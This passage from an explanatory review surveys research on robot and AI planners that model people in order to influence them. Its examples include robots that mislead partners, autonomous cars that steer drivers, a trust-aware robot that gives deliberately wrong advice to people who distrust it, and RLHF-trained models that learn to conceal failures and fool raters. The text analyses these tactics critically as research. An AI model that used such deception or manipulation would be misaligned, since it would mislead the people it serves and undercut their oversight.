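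A robot that models the human as malleable leaves out how people form beliefs. It expects to carry nothing and earn 4. But if the human waited to see what the robot would do and it brought nothing, the human could bring only two plates in the remaining round, and the robot would earn 2. A robot that plans for a trusting human works out what evidence it must provide, and accepts the work of carrying one plate to provide it.

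### Can misleading people help them?

In the plate game, the trick gains the robot 0.4 points and can lose the human 2 points. Losey and Sadigh also ran a simulation in which misleading the human helped both. A human and a robot push a table towards a goal for ten seconds. Each tries to get the table close to the goal without pushing hard. At first, the human believes that effort matters little to the robot, putting its cost parameter at about 0.1 when the true value is around 5.

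The robot that planned for a trusting human began by pulling the table away from the goal. The human concluded that the robot wasn't going to be much help and took over. This robot used more effort in total than robots that planned for an informed or a malleable human, but the table ended up closer to the goal. Both the robot and the human had lower costs than in the other two cases.

Losey and Sadigh call the pull misleading because it suggested that the robot didn't care about reaching the goal. But the human had underestimated how hard pushing was for the robot by a factor of about 50 and was leaving it too much of the work, so raising their estimate at first made it more accurate. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that people benefit from being deceived. A robot that could say "pushing is hard for me" might have helped just as much.

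The plan also relied on the human learning from the pull. When the simulated human never updated their estimate or just expected the robot to repeat its last push, this robot could do worse than the other two. It lost less if it assumed people learn quickly, because it then expected to need fewer pulls.

Losey and Sadigh next tested the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart while a robot also pushed the cart. The robot's objective was to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person involved. In five trials it helped throughout, and in the other five it started by pushing the wrong way. When it started the wrong way, participants spent significantly more time steering, but the pendulum spent less time upright.

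The wrong-way pushes also seem to have changed what people believed. On a seven-point scale, they rated their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright at 5.60 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the other. They were about equally confident that they understood the two robots' goals (5.45 and 5.05), so most didn't notice they had been misled.

One reason for caution is that the first of these scores also covered the statement that the robot had a different objective from the participant, which was true because only the robot had the goal of getting people involved. Participants may also have steered more because the pendulum was falling. And the researchers programmed the wrong-way pushes themselves, so the study tests how people react to such a robot, not whether a planner would choose those pushes.

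The trusting model is a reasonable first guess about people. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites research showing that people are generally poor at detecting deception, and a theory that they assume by default that others are telling the truth. But a planner that models a more sophisticated partner may still withhold information. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) found, as Emmons and colleagues did, that a robot and a person with the same goal sometimes get more reward when the robot withholds information.

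### How many steps ahead?

"Trusting" and "rational" are two points on a longer scale. Researchers who study theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think, often assign each agent a level of reasoning and assume it models the other party as one level below itself. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses such levels to study a buyer who hides their tastes from a seller.

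The buyer stands between an apple and an orange, walks to one of them and eats it. The seller watches, guesses how much the buyer likes each fruit, and sets prices for a second round in which the buyer must buy one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

| Level | Agent | What it assumes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Its choice won't affect prices | Picks the fruit that is worth most after the walk |
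| 0 | Seller | The buyer is at level −1 | Takes the choice at face value |
| 1 | Buyer | The seller is at level 0 | Fakes its preferences |
| 2 | Seller | The buyer is at level 1 | Discounts choices that a faker would make |
| 3 | Buyer | The seller is at level 2 | Finds little left to fake |

Suppose the orange is 9 steps away and worth 9.5 to the buyer, while the apple is 1 step away and worth 0.5. A buyer who walks to the orange gains 0.5, but the level-0 seller learns that the buyer values it at 9 or more and charges just under 9 in the second round. The buyer gains about 0.5 more, for a total of about 1. If the buyer walks to the apple, they lose 0.5, but the seller then charges only about 5 for the orange, so the buyer gains 4.5 in the second round, for a total of 4. A level-1 buyer works this out and therefore eats the apple.

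A level-2 seller knows that a level-1 buyer would take an apple that close whichever fruit they preferred, so it learns nothing from the choice and prices both fruits equally. If the buyer walks to the distant fruit, the seller takes this as very strong evidence that they like that fruit. A level-3 buyer who showed their real preference would be charged a high price, so they mostly behave like a level-1 buyer.

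Deception therefore starts at level 1. A level-2 seller sees through it, but this doesn't make the buyer honest. The buyer still eats the nearby apple, which no longer misleads the seller because the seller has stopped drawing conclusions from it.

Alon and colleagues stress that modelling other minds leads to deception only when the two parties' interests also conflict. They cite an estimate that people reason an average of about 1.6 levels deep. If that is roughly right, a planner that can reason a few levels deep will meet many people who can't detect its deception.

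### The cost of too much suspicion

Reasoning at the highest possible level can backfire. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) simulates twelve rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender proposes how to split 1 unit of money, and a receiver accepts or rejects the split. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing.

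The simplest senders come in two types. Bargainers start by offering almost nothing and offer more when the receiver rejects. Random senders ignore the receiver's answers. A level-0 receiver can usually tell from the first offer which type it faces. It rejects a bargainer's low offers to get higher ones, but accepts nearly anything from a random sender, because rejecting would not change the next offer.

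A level-1 sender exploits this by posing as random. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a bargainer would be very unlikely to make. Once the receiver decides that the sender is random, the sender makes the same very low offer repeatedly. The receiver keeps believing the sender is random, because a random sender is just as likely to produce a run of identical low offers as any other particular sequence.

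A level-2 receiver recognises the pose and responds by rejecting low offers to seem harder to please than it is, which gets it better offers.

However, the level-2 receiver's sophistication is a handicap with simpler partners. It needs about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, while a level-0 receiver needs about two. Overthinking also makes it too passive with bargainers, which its model doesn't include. It mistakes their low offers for random ones and accepts them, so it loses money and never finds out that rejecting them would have brought better offers.

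The receiver suspects a trick only when the sender's behaviour looks deliberate. When Alon and colleagues made all the agents choose more erratically, the level-2 receiver attributed a random sender's offers to noise rather than to a plan to deceive it.

### Noticing deception without understanding it

A person who can't reason as far as the planner may still notice that something is wrong. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives the level-0 receiver a way to do this. The receiver still can't represent a level-1 sender, but it can check whether the sender behaves like any type it knows.

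In one check, the receiver looks at the pattern of offers. It simulates many sequences of offers from each known type and compresses them with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. It then compresses the offers it actually received and compares the results. A low offer repeated ten times shrinks much more than ten typical random offers, so the receiver can detect the run of identical offers that it missed using Bayes' rule.

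The other check compares the receiver's total winnings with the winnings it expected from each type of sender. Without the alarm, the deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

If no known type passes both checks, the receiver rejects every offer for the rest of the game. This hurts both players, but the sender can predict it, so it has a reason to avoid setting off the alarm. In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the alarm cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

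The sender still pretended to be random, but more convincingly, by varying its offers and giving away enough to keep the receiver's winnings in the expected range. It set off the alarm only when staying undetected would have meant giving up too much.

The alarm did not always help the receiver. At strict settings, the receiver mistook truly random senders for deceivers and ended games that would have been profitable. Some settings cut the receiver's winnings by more than half, so a more equal split could still leave the receiver with less money. No setting worked best against every sender.

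The alarm deters low offers only if the sender's model of the receiver includes it. The sender makes better offers because it predicts what the alarm will do. A sender whose model left out the alarm would keep making low offers until the receiver stopped cooperating.

### Persuading a judge who knows the motive

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a planner can influence even a person who makes no errors, knows the planner's motive and knows exactly how it chooses what to reveal.

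In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and cares equally about both kinds of mistake. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, such as which forensic tests to run, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why.

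With no evidence, the judge always acquits, because guilt is less likely than innocence. A perfectly accurate investigation leads to conviction 30% of the time. But the prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always incriminates guilty defendants and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent people. When the judge sees an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is

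$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

This is just enough to make the judge willing to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge convicts when indifferent, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants while knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent. The seller described earlier, who recommended every good product and half of the bad ones to a perfectly rational customer, used the same method.

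The judge's beliefs are accurate on average. An incriminating result raises the probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.5, and any other result lowers it to 0. Since 60% of results are incriminating, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as before the investigation. Bayes' rule guarantees this for any investigation. The prosecutor can choose how the judge's beliefs spread around the average, but can't change the average itself.

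The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision changes abruptly at a 0.5 probability of guilt. Evidence of innocence doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted anyway. The prosecutor's best investigation therefore leaves the judge certain of innocence when they acquit and only barely convinced of guilt when they convict.

The same reasoning limits what the prosecutor can achieve. Suppose the judge convicts a fraction $q$ of defendants. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so the judge's average belief is at least $q/2$. That average must equal the prior, $\mu$, so $q$ can't be more than $2\mu$. With a prior of 30%, no strategy can get a rational judge to convict more than 60% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver can give the sender a better expected outcome than committing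 to the best investigation.

| What the prosecutor does | How the judge responds | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "guilty" | Believes it | 100% | 30% |
| Always says "guilty" | Ignores it | 0% | 70% |
| Commits to a perfectly accurate investigation | Uses the result | 30% | 100% |
| Commits to the best investigation for the prosecutor | Uses the result | 60% | 70% |

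Modelling the judge as rational instead of trusting lowers the conviction rate from 100% to 60%, which is still twice the 30% an open prosecutor would have obtained. The judge reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if they had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so the investigation leaves the judge no worse off than having no evidence. But it leads the judge to convict 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants, and the prosecutor could have chosen an accurate investigation that would have cleared them.

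The prosecutor's choice is clearly influence, and it is also observation interference if an accurate investigation would have been just as easy. It isn't manipulation as defined earlier, because the judge sees exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, the 30 wrongful convictions would still count as deception, because the judge treats those defendants just as if the evidence had proved them guilty.

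Closer goals do not necessarily fix the problem. In Crawford and Sobel's model, communication improves as the sender's bias shrinks, but Kamenica and Gentzkow find that when the sender can commit, bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can reduce how much the sender reveals.

### What if the planner can't commit?

The prosecutor's success depends on being unable to change or hide the result. If the prosecutor could report anything after seeing the evidence, they would always report guilt. The judge would know this and ignore the report, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero.

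Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is common. US law requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the defendant. Drug companies must register the design of a trial before they enrol patients, and a school that gives only broad grades commits itself to revealing little about each student. A planner that runs the same published code for every user is arguably committed too, provided that users know what the code does. The plate-carrying robot needs no commitment, because its message is an action with real consequences. A robot that found carrying very easy would lose by bringing only one plate, so a human who sees it bring one can infer that it doesn't find carrying very easy.

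Language models usually have neither safeguard. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used Bayesian persuasion to design a test in which one model tries to change another's opinion on a debate topic. They then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to persuade a second model that stayed fixed. The small model became about as persuasive as much larger ones, and its skill carried over to other listeners.

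Cheng and You present this as influence through selective disclosure without deception, but their training setup does not prevent deception. The persuader learns the true state before writing its message, and its reward depends on the listener's final opinion, with no penalty for false statements. The theory's limit on persuasion also applies only if the listener updates its beliefs correctly. The 45 people who checked the listener's changes of opinion found them mostly reasonable in direction and size. This gives some support for using the listener as a stand-in but does not make it a rational judge.

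*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to do without advance commitment by having the persuader explain, during the conversation, how it decides what to reveal. A salesperson might say that they recommend every good product and some of the bad ones. If the explanation is true, the listener has the same information the judge had. But if nothing holds the persuader to its stated rule, a suspicious listener has reason to doubt the explanation, and a trusting one will believe it whether or not it is true.

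## What have robots done when planning around people?

The self-driving car that slows a speeding driver by pulling in front comes from research that began in the mid-2010s. Until then, autonomous cars usually predicted where other drivers would go and stayed out of their way. This was safe, but it made the cars defensive and hard for other drivers to understand. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) pointed out that drivers react to an autonomous car whether or not its planner accounts for this, and built a planner that does. It produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed individually: merging in front of drivers to slow them down, blocking two lanes to move them into a third, and backing up slightly at an intersection so that they would cross first.

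### Planning the driver's reply

The planner's human model, $g$, is itself an optimisation:

$$g(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}_H} \; R_H(s^0, \mathbf{a}_R, \mathbf{a}_H)$$

The driver takes the car's plan $\mathbf{a}_R$ as given and picks the actions $\mathbf{a}_H$ that maximize their own reward, $R_H$. Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg game. Because the car moves first, it can choose its plan to bring about a particular response from the driver.

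Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, explains how the car does this almost in real time. It estimates $R_H$ beforehand from recordings of someone driving in a simulator. On the road, it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. To improve a plan, it calculates how a small change in its own actions would affect its reward:

$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{a}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{a}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{a}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{a}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{a}_R}$$

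The first term is the direct effect, and the product after it is the effect through the driver's best reply, $\mathbf{a}_H^*$. A planner that treats other cars as moving obstacles leaves out that product.

Suppose a driver likes to travel at 30 metres per second. An autonomous car can move a fraction $a$ of the way into their lane, which lowers the safe speed behind it to $30 - 20a$. The driver loses points equal to the squared difference between their speed and the speed they like, plus the squared difference between their speed and the safe speed. Their best response is the midpoint, $30 - 10a$. The car loses 1 point for each metre per second of the driver's speed and $10a^2$ points for leaving its own lane. If it assumes the driver's speed is fixed, it stays in its lane. If it predicts the driver's response, its total is $-30 + 10a - 10a^2$, which is highest at $a = 1/2$, so it moves halfway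 into the driver's lane and the driver slows to 25 metres per second.

Sadigh assumes that the driver correctly predicts what the car will do over the next moment. The modelled driver has no false belief about the car's plan, so the planner can't gain by creating one. Instead, it influences the driver by changing which option is best for them, which is closer to coercion than to deception. The model also leaves out suspicion, because the driver responds to the car's plan without trying to influence it. Sadigh notes that the model would not work well against an adversary.

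Ten people with at least two years of driving experience tested the planner in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In these tests, the designers rewarded the car directly for particular effects on the driver, such as a lower speed. The participants drove significantly more slowly when the car had that reward. With other rewards, the car moved them significantly to the left or right, or got more of them to cross an intersection first. Their reactions went in the predicted direction but did not match the model exactly. In simulation, the car also cut in front of a driver when its goal was simply to reach its destination sooner.

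Researchers soon proposed using such cars for public purposes. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) describes autonomous cars that rearrange human drivers so that a road can carry more traffic. It acknowledges that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" a driver's actions. To keep the calculation manageable, each car's planner includes its influence on only one driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed.

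### Charging the car for inconvenience

As planners got better at predicting drivers, their cars went from timid to aggressive. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, kept the leader–follower calculation and changed what the car optimises. They gave it the cost

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \, \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ covers the car's own safety, speed and comfort, $C_H$ is the driver's cost under the car's plan, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what the driver's cost would have been in some alternative situation. The weight $\lambda$ sets how courteous the car is. The car pays for making the driver worse off than in the alternative but earns nothing for making them better off. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

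In the example above, the driver loses 50 points when the car moves halfway into their lane and none when it stays out. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the car moves only a quarter of the way, the driver slows to 27.5, and their loss falls to 12.5 points. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the car moves a tenth of the way and the driver slows to 29. At any finite weight, the car still steers this driver at least slightly, because the driver loses almost no points from the first small movement.

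Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulation. As the weight rose, the car left a larger gap when it merged, until the driver no longer had to brake. When the driver was going faster, a courteous car slowed down and merged behind them.

The result also depends on the alternative. In one simulation, a driver wants to turn right while the autonomous car approaches from their left:

| What would have happened otherwise | What the courteous car does |
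|---|---|
| The car was not there | Slows down and lets the driver go first |
| The car did whatever was best for the driver | Slows down and lets the driver go first |
| The car kept doing what it was doing | Goes first |

Harm is hard to define for the same reason. A designer who chooses the last alternative can call the car courteous even though the driver has to wait.

Courtesy to one driver can also mean obstructing another. In another simulation, an obstacle blocked the autonomous car's lane, so it had to pass through the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. When courtesy was weighted heavily enough, the autonomous car first backed up to keep the car behind it from pulling out in front of the human driver. The courtesy term covered only the human driver, so there was no penalty for blocking the other car.

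The term is also limited as a defence against manipulation because it depends only on the driver's costs. It would not penalise a car for misleading a driver who ended up no worse off than in the alternative.

Sun and colleagues studied how people drive, though not how they react to courteous cars. They fitted cost functions to 100 recorded lane changes from a California highway and tried to reproduce another 53. The version with a courtesy term came significantly closer to what the drivers had done, which suggests that people allow for the inconvenience they cause. Being considerate may not slow a car down. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018), 21 people shared a simulated highway with a car that had six settings for selfishness. Both the person and the car merged faster when the setting balanced their rewards.

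### When drivers stop giving way

The leader–follower planner assumes that a driver will react to the same manoeuvre in the same way every time. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested this by having people meet such a car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car's reward was higher when the person drove more slowly. Online, 45 participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or pass. Another 10 drove in a simulator.

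The online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first, both on the highway and at the intersection. At the roundabout they rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. The drivers in the simulator got significantly further along the road by the end in all three settings, because they had learned to expect the car's manoeuvres and avoid them. Learning to drive the simulator probably doesn't explain all of their improvement, since they had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores.

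The researchers' remedy was to make the robot less predictable. In the most successful version, the robot models what the person believes about whether it will avoid a collision, and its reward becomes

$$R_R + \lambda\, H(b')$$

where $b'$ is the person's belief after the encounter and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the person is considering two possibilities, $H$ is highest when they think both are equally likely. The modelled person is a trusting one, like the trusting human in Losey and Sadigh's plate game.

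Unlike the 2016 planner, which had no reason to affect what drivers believed, the new planner earns reward directly for leaving people unsure. This is more obfuscation than deception, because it keeps both possibilities open.

This robot slowed all five kinds of simulated driver more than the original planner did. Sagheb and colleagues then tested the approach on 11 people, who carried blocks across a room to build a tower while a drone flew across their path. Each person encountered a predictable drone 25 times, which always gave way at the same distance, and an unpredictable one 25 times, which switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. The predictable drone spent significantly more time backing away from people.

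This is good evidence that people gave way to the unpredictable drone more often. It is weaker evidence that unpredictability stops influence from fading, because the predictable drone's loss of influence between the first eight crossings and the last eight was not statistically significant. Some of the difference may also have come from the drone's aggressive setting, in which it gave way only when a person was very close.

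In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues took a more general approach and modelled how people adapt. Their framework describes a person with three equations:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t), \qquad z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

Here $z$ is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively, and $\phi$ determines how that strategy changes in response to the robot. Because $\phi$ can change too, a driver who once became more cautious after a car cut in may later start speeding up to block it. The robot can see where the cars are but must infer $z$ and $\phi$ from what the person does. The 2016 planner is a simplified version in which the driver's way of reacting never changes.

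A planner with this model can weigh getting a driver to slow down now against making that driver more aggressive later. In simulated driving, pursuit and object-handling tasks, it influenced simulated people more consistently than existing methods did. The paper also reports two studies with people: the drone experiment and a new one in which 20 people drove alongside a simulated autonomous car. Over more than 25 encounters, the framework and simplified planners derived from it controlled their influence on people better than earlier methods did.

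Sagheb and colleagues present this as a way to regulate influence, and a planner that foresees resentment may hold back. But if its reward favours exploiting people, the same model can help it do so for longer. The earlier planner did not model people's ability to adapt, so adapting gave them some protection from it.

### A robot that profits from distrust

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) compared two planners entirely in simulation. The task, the reward and the way trust changed were the same for both. The planners differed only in what they expected a distrustful person to do, so the comparison isolates the effect of the human model.

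A robot and a person search 15 sites in a town for threats. At each site the robot goes in first, scans for danger, and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. They share a reward that penalises injuries and lost time. Combining the two penalties gives these costs:

| Points lost | Threat present | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Person wears gear | 61 | 50 |
| Person does not wear gear | 110 | 6 |

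The gear is therefore worth wearing if the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. After each site, they see whether the advice was right. Correct advice adds 10 to $\alpha$ and wrong advice adds 20 to $\beta$, so trust is easier to lose than to gain. In one planner's model, a person who rejects the advice relies instead on the intelligence they received before the mission. In the other planner's model, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends.

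Suppose $\alpha$ is 50 and $\beta$ is 100, which makes trust 1/3, and the robot is sure there is a threat. If the person does the opposite of advice they reject, recommending the gear gets them to wear it only a third of the time, for an average loss of about 94 points. The robot does better by giving the wrong advice, because recommending against the gear gets them to wear it two-thirds of the time and lowers the average loss to 77.

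The wrong advice also helps the planner at later sites. When the person finds the threat, their trust falls to 29%, so they will do the opposite of the next recommendation 71% of the time. Honest advice would have raised their trust to 38% and made them harder to predict. A person who always does the opposite is as useful to the planner as one who always obeys. The planner will mislead someone whose trust is exactly 50%, as long as more sites remain. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 100, one wrong recommendation lowers trust to 45%, while a correct one raises it only to 52%, so lying makes the person predictable sooner.

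None of this works on a person who ignores advice they distrust. If that person would choose the gear with probability $q$ on their own, they wear it with probability $1/3 + 2q/3$ after honest advice and $2q/3$ after wrong advice. The planner that predicts this response therefore gives honest advice.

Guo and colleagues simulated the mission 10,000 times for each combination of expected and actual behaviour. They also tested a trust-seeking reward, which gives the robot a bonus whenever its advice is correct. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site and shrinks almost to nothing by the last. The table shows results for an initial trust of 0.33 and a robot with accurate sensors. Scores closer to zero are better.

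| Robot expects distrustful people to | They actually | Score | Final trust | Score with trust bonus | Final trust with trust bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768 | 0.22 | −833 | 0.35 |
| Do the opposite | Ignore the robot | −809 | 0.22 | −763 | 0.35 |
| Ignore the robot | Ignore the robot | −711 | 0.48 | −713 | 0.48 |
| Ignore the robot | Do the opposite | −878 | 0.48 | −877 | 0.48 |

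A wrong model lowered the score by 98 points when people ignored the robot and by 110 when they did the opposite. Better sensors did not help when the model was wrong. A robot with much less accurate sensors scored −803 and −876 in those two cases, about the same as the robot with accurate sensors. When people started with a trust of 0.67, a wrong model lowered the score by at most 21 points, because the two planners' predictions differ mainly for people who distrust the robot.

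The bonus works only partly. It raises final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 for the robot that expects people to do the opposite of what it advises, but changing that robot's human model raises trust to 0.48. The bonus improves the score if people actually ignore the robot and lowers it if they do the opposite. Near the end of the mission, when the bonus is small and little time remains to benefit from trust, the robot still gives wrong advice to people who distrust it.

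The robot shares the person's goal throughout, and its wrong advice usually leads them to do the right thing. Someone who puts on the gear because the robot advised against it is not deceived about the threat in Ward and colleagues' sense, since they act as they would if they had seen the threat. But they end up thinking an accurate robot is unreliable. The robot has also manipulated them, because it chose its advice for an effect they could not see.

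The planner that expects people to ignore it is honest partly because it assumes its information is more accurate than theirs. When Guo and colleagues made the robot treat the person's information as the accurate estimate instead, the robot did better when the person distrusted it. The other planner makes the extreme assumption that people who distrust it will consistently do the opposite of what it says. Psychologists have reported reverse psychology between people, but few people would respond to a robot that way.

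### Steering people into revealing their goals

Robots can also influence people to learn about them. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that inches forward at an intersection to find out whether another driver will let it through. An attentive driver will probably brake, but a distracted one may not. In simulation and in tests with people, this kind of probing identified drivers' characteristics significantly more accurately than just watching them did.

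Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, apply the idea to both partners and opponents. Their robot has a list of goals that the person might have and a set of predicted behaviours for each. It looks for critical decision points, which are situations where people with different goals would do different things. For example, someone with a handful of kale will put it in a bowl if they are making salad and in a pan if they are making stew. The robot measures how informative a situation $s$ is, given the history $H$ of what has happened so far, by adding up the disagreements between every pair of goals:

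$$M(s, H) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_i(\cdot \mid s, H),\; \bar\pi_j(\cdot \mid s, H)\big)$$

Here $\bar\pi_i$ gives the probability that a person with goal $i$ takes each action, and $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The robot searches several moves ahead for a plan that makes progress on its own task and brings the person to an informative situation.

In the cooperative version, a robot takes turns with a person to cook one of 30 meals, without knowing which. The robot starts with steps that many recipes share. These are unlikely to be wasted, and once they are done, the person has to do something specific to their recipe. For example, if the robot has narrowed the likely meals to parfait and oatmeal, it can fetch a spoon, which both need, and see whether the person reaches for sugar or salt.

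The meals took 18.7 steps on average. With a simulated person, this robot added 0.7 unnecessary steps. A robot that sought information without first favouring generally useful steps added 7.0, and one that updated its guesses without steering the person added 11.0. Ghose and colleagues also cooked two meals with a physical robot, but one of the researchers played the person.

In the competitive version, a robot seeker tries to catch a hider following one of several routes to a hiding place. If the hider sees the seeker, they make an evasive move and then return to their route. The seeker exploits this by showing itself so that the hider flees towards a decision point, then moving out of view. The hider thinks the danger has passed and continues, which reveals where they are going.

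In all four simulated environments, the seeker caught hiders faster than seekers that explored at random or simply chased them. In tests on physical robots, where a researcher steered the hider, it took 27 time steps on average, 39 fewer than the random explorer and 24 fewer than the chaser.

Changing the person's role changed the robot's tactics more than its aim:

| | Cooking | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
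| Person's role | Partner | Opponent |
| What the robot wants to know | Which meal they are making | Which route they are following |
| How it steers them | Uses up steps that many recipes share | Frightens them towards a decision point |
| Does it hide from them? | No | Yes |
| What it can see | Everything in the kitchen | Only what is in its camera's view |

The sugar-fetching robot described earlier hid its goal from an adversary and showed it to a partner because its designers gave it a different objective for each. This robot tries to learn both people's goals, because knowing someone's goal is useful for helping them and for catching them, so it steers both. It conceals itself only from the hider, because only its model of the hider includes a reaction to seeing the robot.

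This comparison is less controlled than the one between Guo and colleagues' two planners. The task, the number of possible situations and what the robot could see all changed along with the person's role, so any of them could account for the difference in tactics. In both tasks, an important assumption is that the person sticks to a single goal and never considers what the robot is trying to do. That assumption is fairly safe for someone making a smoothie, but a hider who worked out the seeker's strategy could take a false turn at the decision point, which would count as evidence for the wrong route in the seeker's model.

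The cook also has no reason to keep the recipe secret, so the robot could ask. Ghose and colleagues reply that talking is sometimes impractical, such as when the person has a disability that affects communication or is already in another conversation, and that a request like "oatmeal" leaves many details open. But the robot could at least explain beforehand why it starts with the general steps, and it would probably lose nothing by doing so, whereas the seeker's plan would stop working if the seeker explained it to the hider.

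## What human model does training on human feedback assume?

The robots described so far predict how a person will respond and plan around that prediction. A chatbot can learn to mislead people without predicting anything about them, because of how its developers train it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers interpret raters' choices using a formula that assumes raters make random errors but know everything relevant about what they are judging.

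### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a base model that can already answer questions. The model writes two answers, $y$ and $y'$, to a prompt $x$, and a rater picks the one they prefer. After collecting many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$. They assume that raters choose according to

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[\,r(x,y) - r(x,y')\,]\big)}$$

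Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, which is the noisy-rational formula for two options. The standard version, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out, fixes β at 1, so the raters' choices determine the scale of the scores. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula.

The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model:

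$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how much the trained model's answers differ from the base model's, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution to this problem, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to

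$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

Suppose the base model conceals a failure in 5% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers 2 points above the rest. The trained model then conceals failures 28% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 74% of the time with $\lambda = 0.5$. Optimisation amplifies the error in the scores, but Shapira and colleagues point out that the error itself has to come from the comparisons. A reward model can also look accurate before it is used for training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the reward seems to predict what people will accept, but training on it makes acceptable outputs rarer.

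### Where the human model is

The trained model does not need to represent a rater in any of these steps. During training, the model generates answers, and those that score well are reinforced. This process replaces the search that a robot's planner would run using an explicit human model. The reward model takes the place of the person, and any mistake in how developers interpret the raters affects what the language model learns to produce.

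Random errors do little damage because the formula allows for them. If raters are noisy-rational and see everything that happened, enough comparisons determine the value of every outcome up to a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. But the formula has no term for what raters don't know. If they usually prefer an answer that conceals a failure because they don't know about the failure, the reward model scores concealment as something people want.

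*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case from 2017 in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked as if it was holding the ball, and the raters approved.

### Rewarding how things look

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF does in such cases. Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value to the rater, and $O(s)$ the part the rater sees. From what they see, the rater forms a belief $B$ about what happened, and then makes a noisy-rational choice between the outcomes they believe in. Standard RLHF leaves out $B$, so the value it learns for an outcome is

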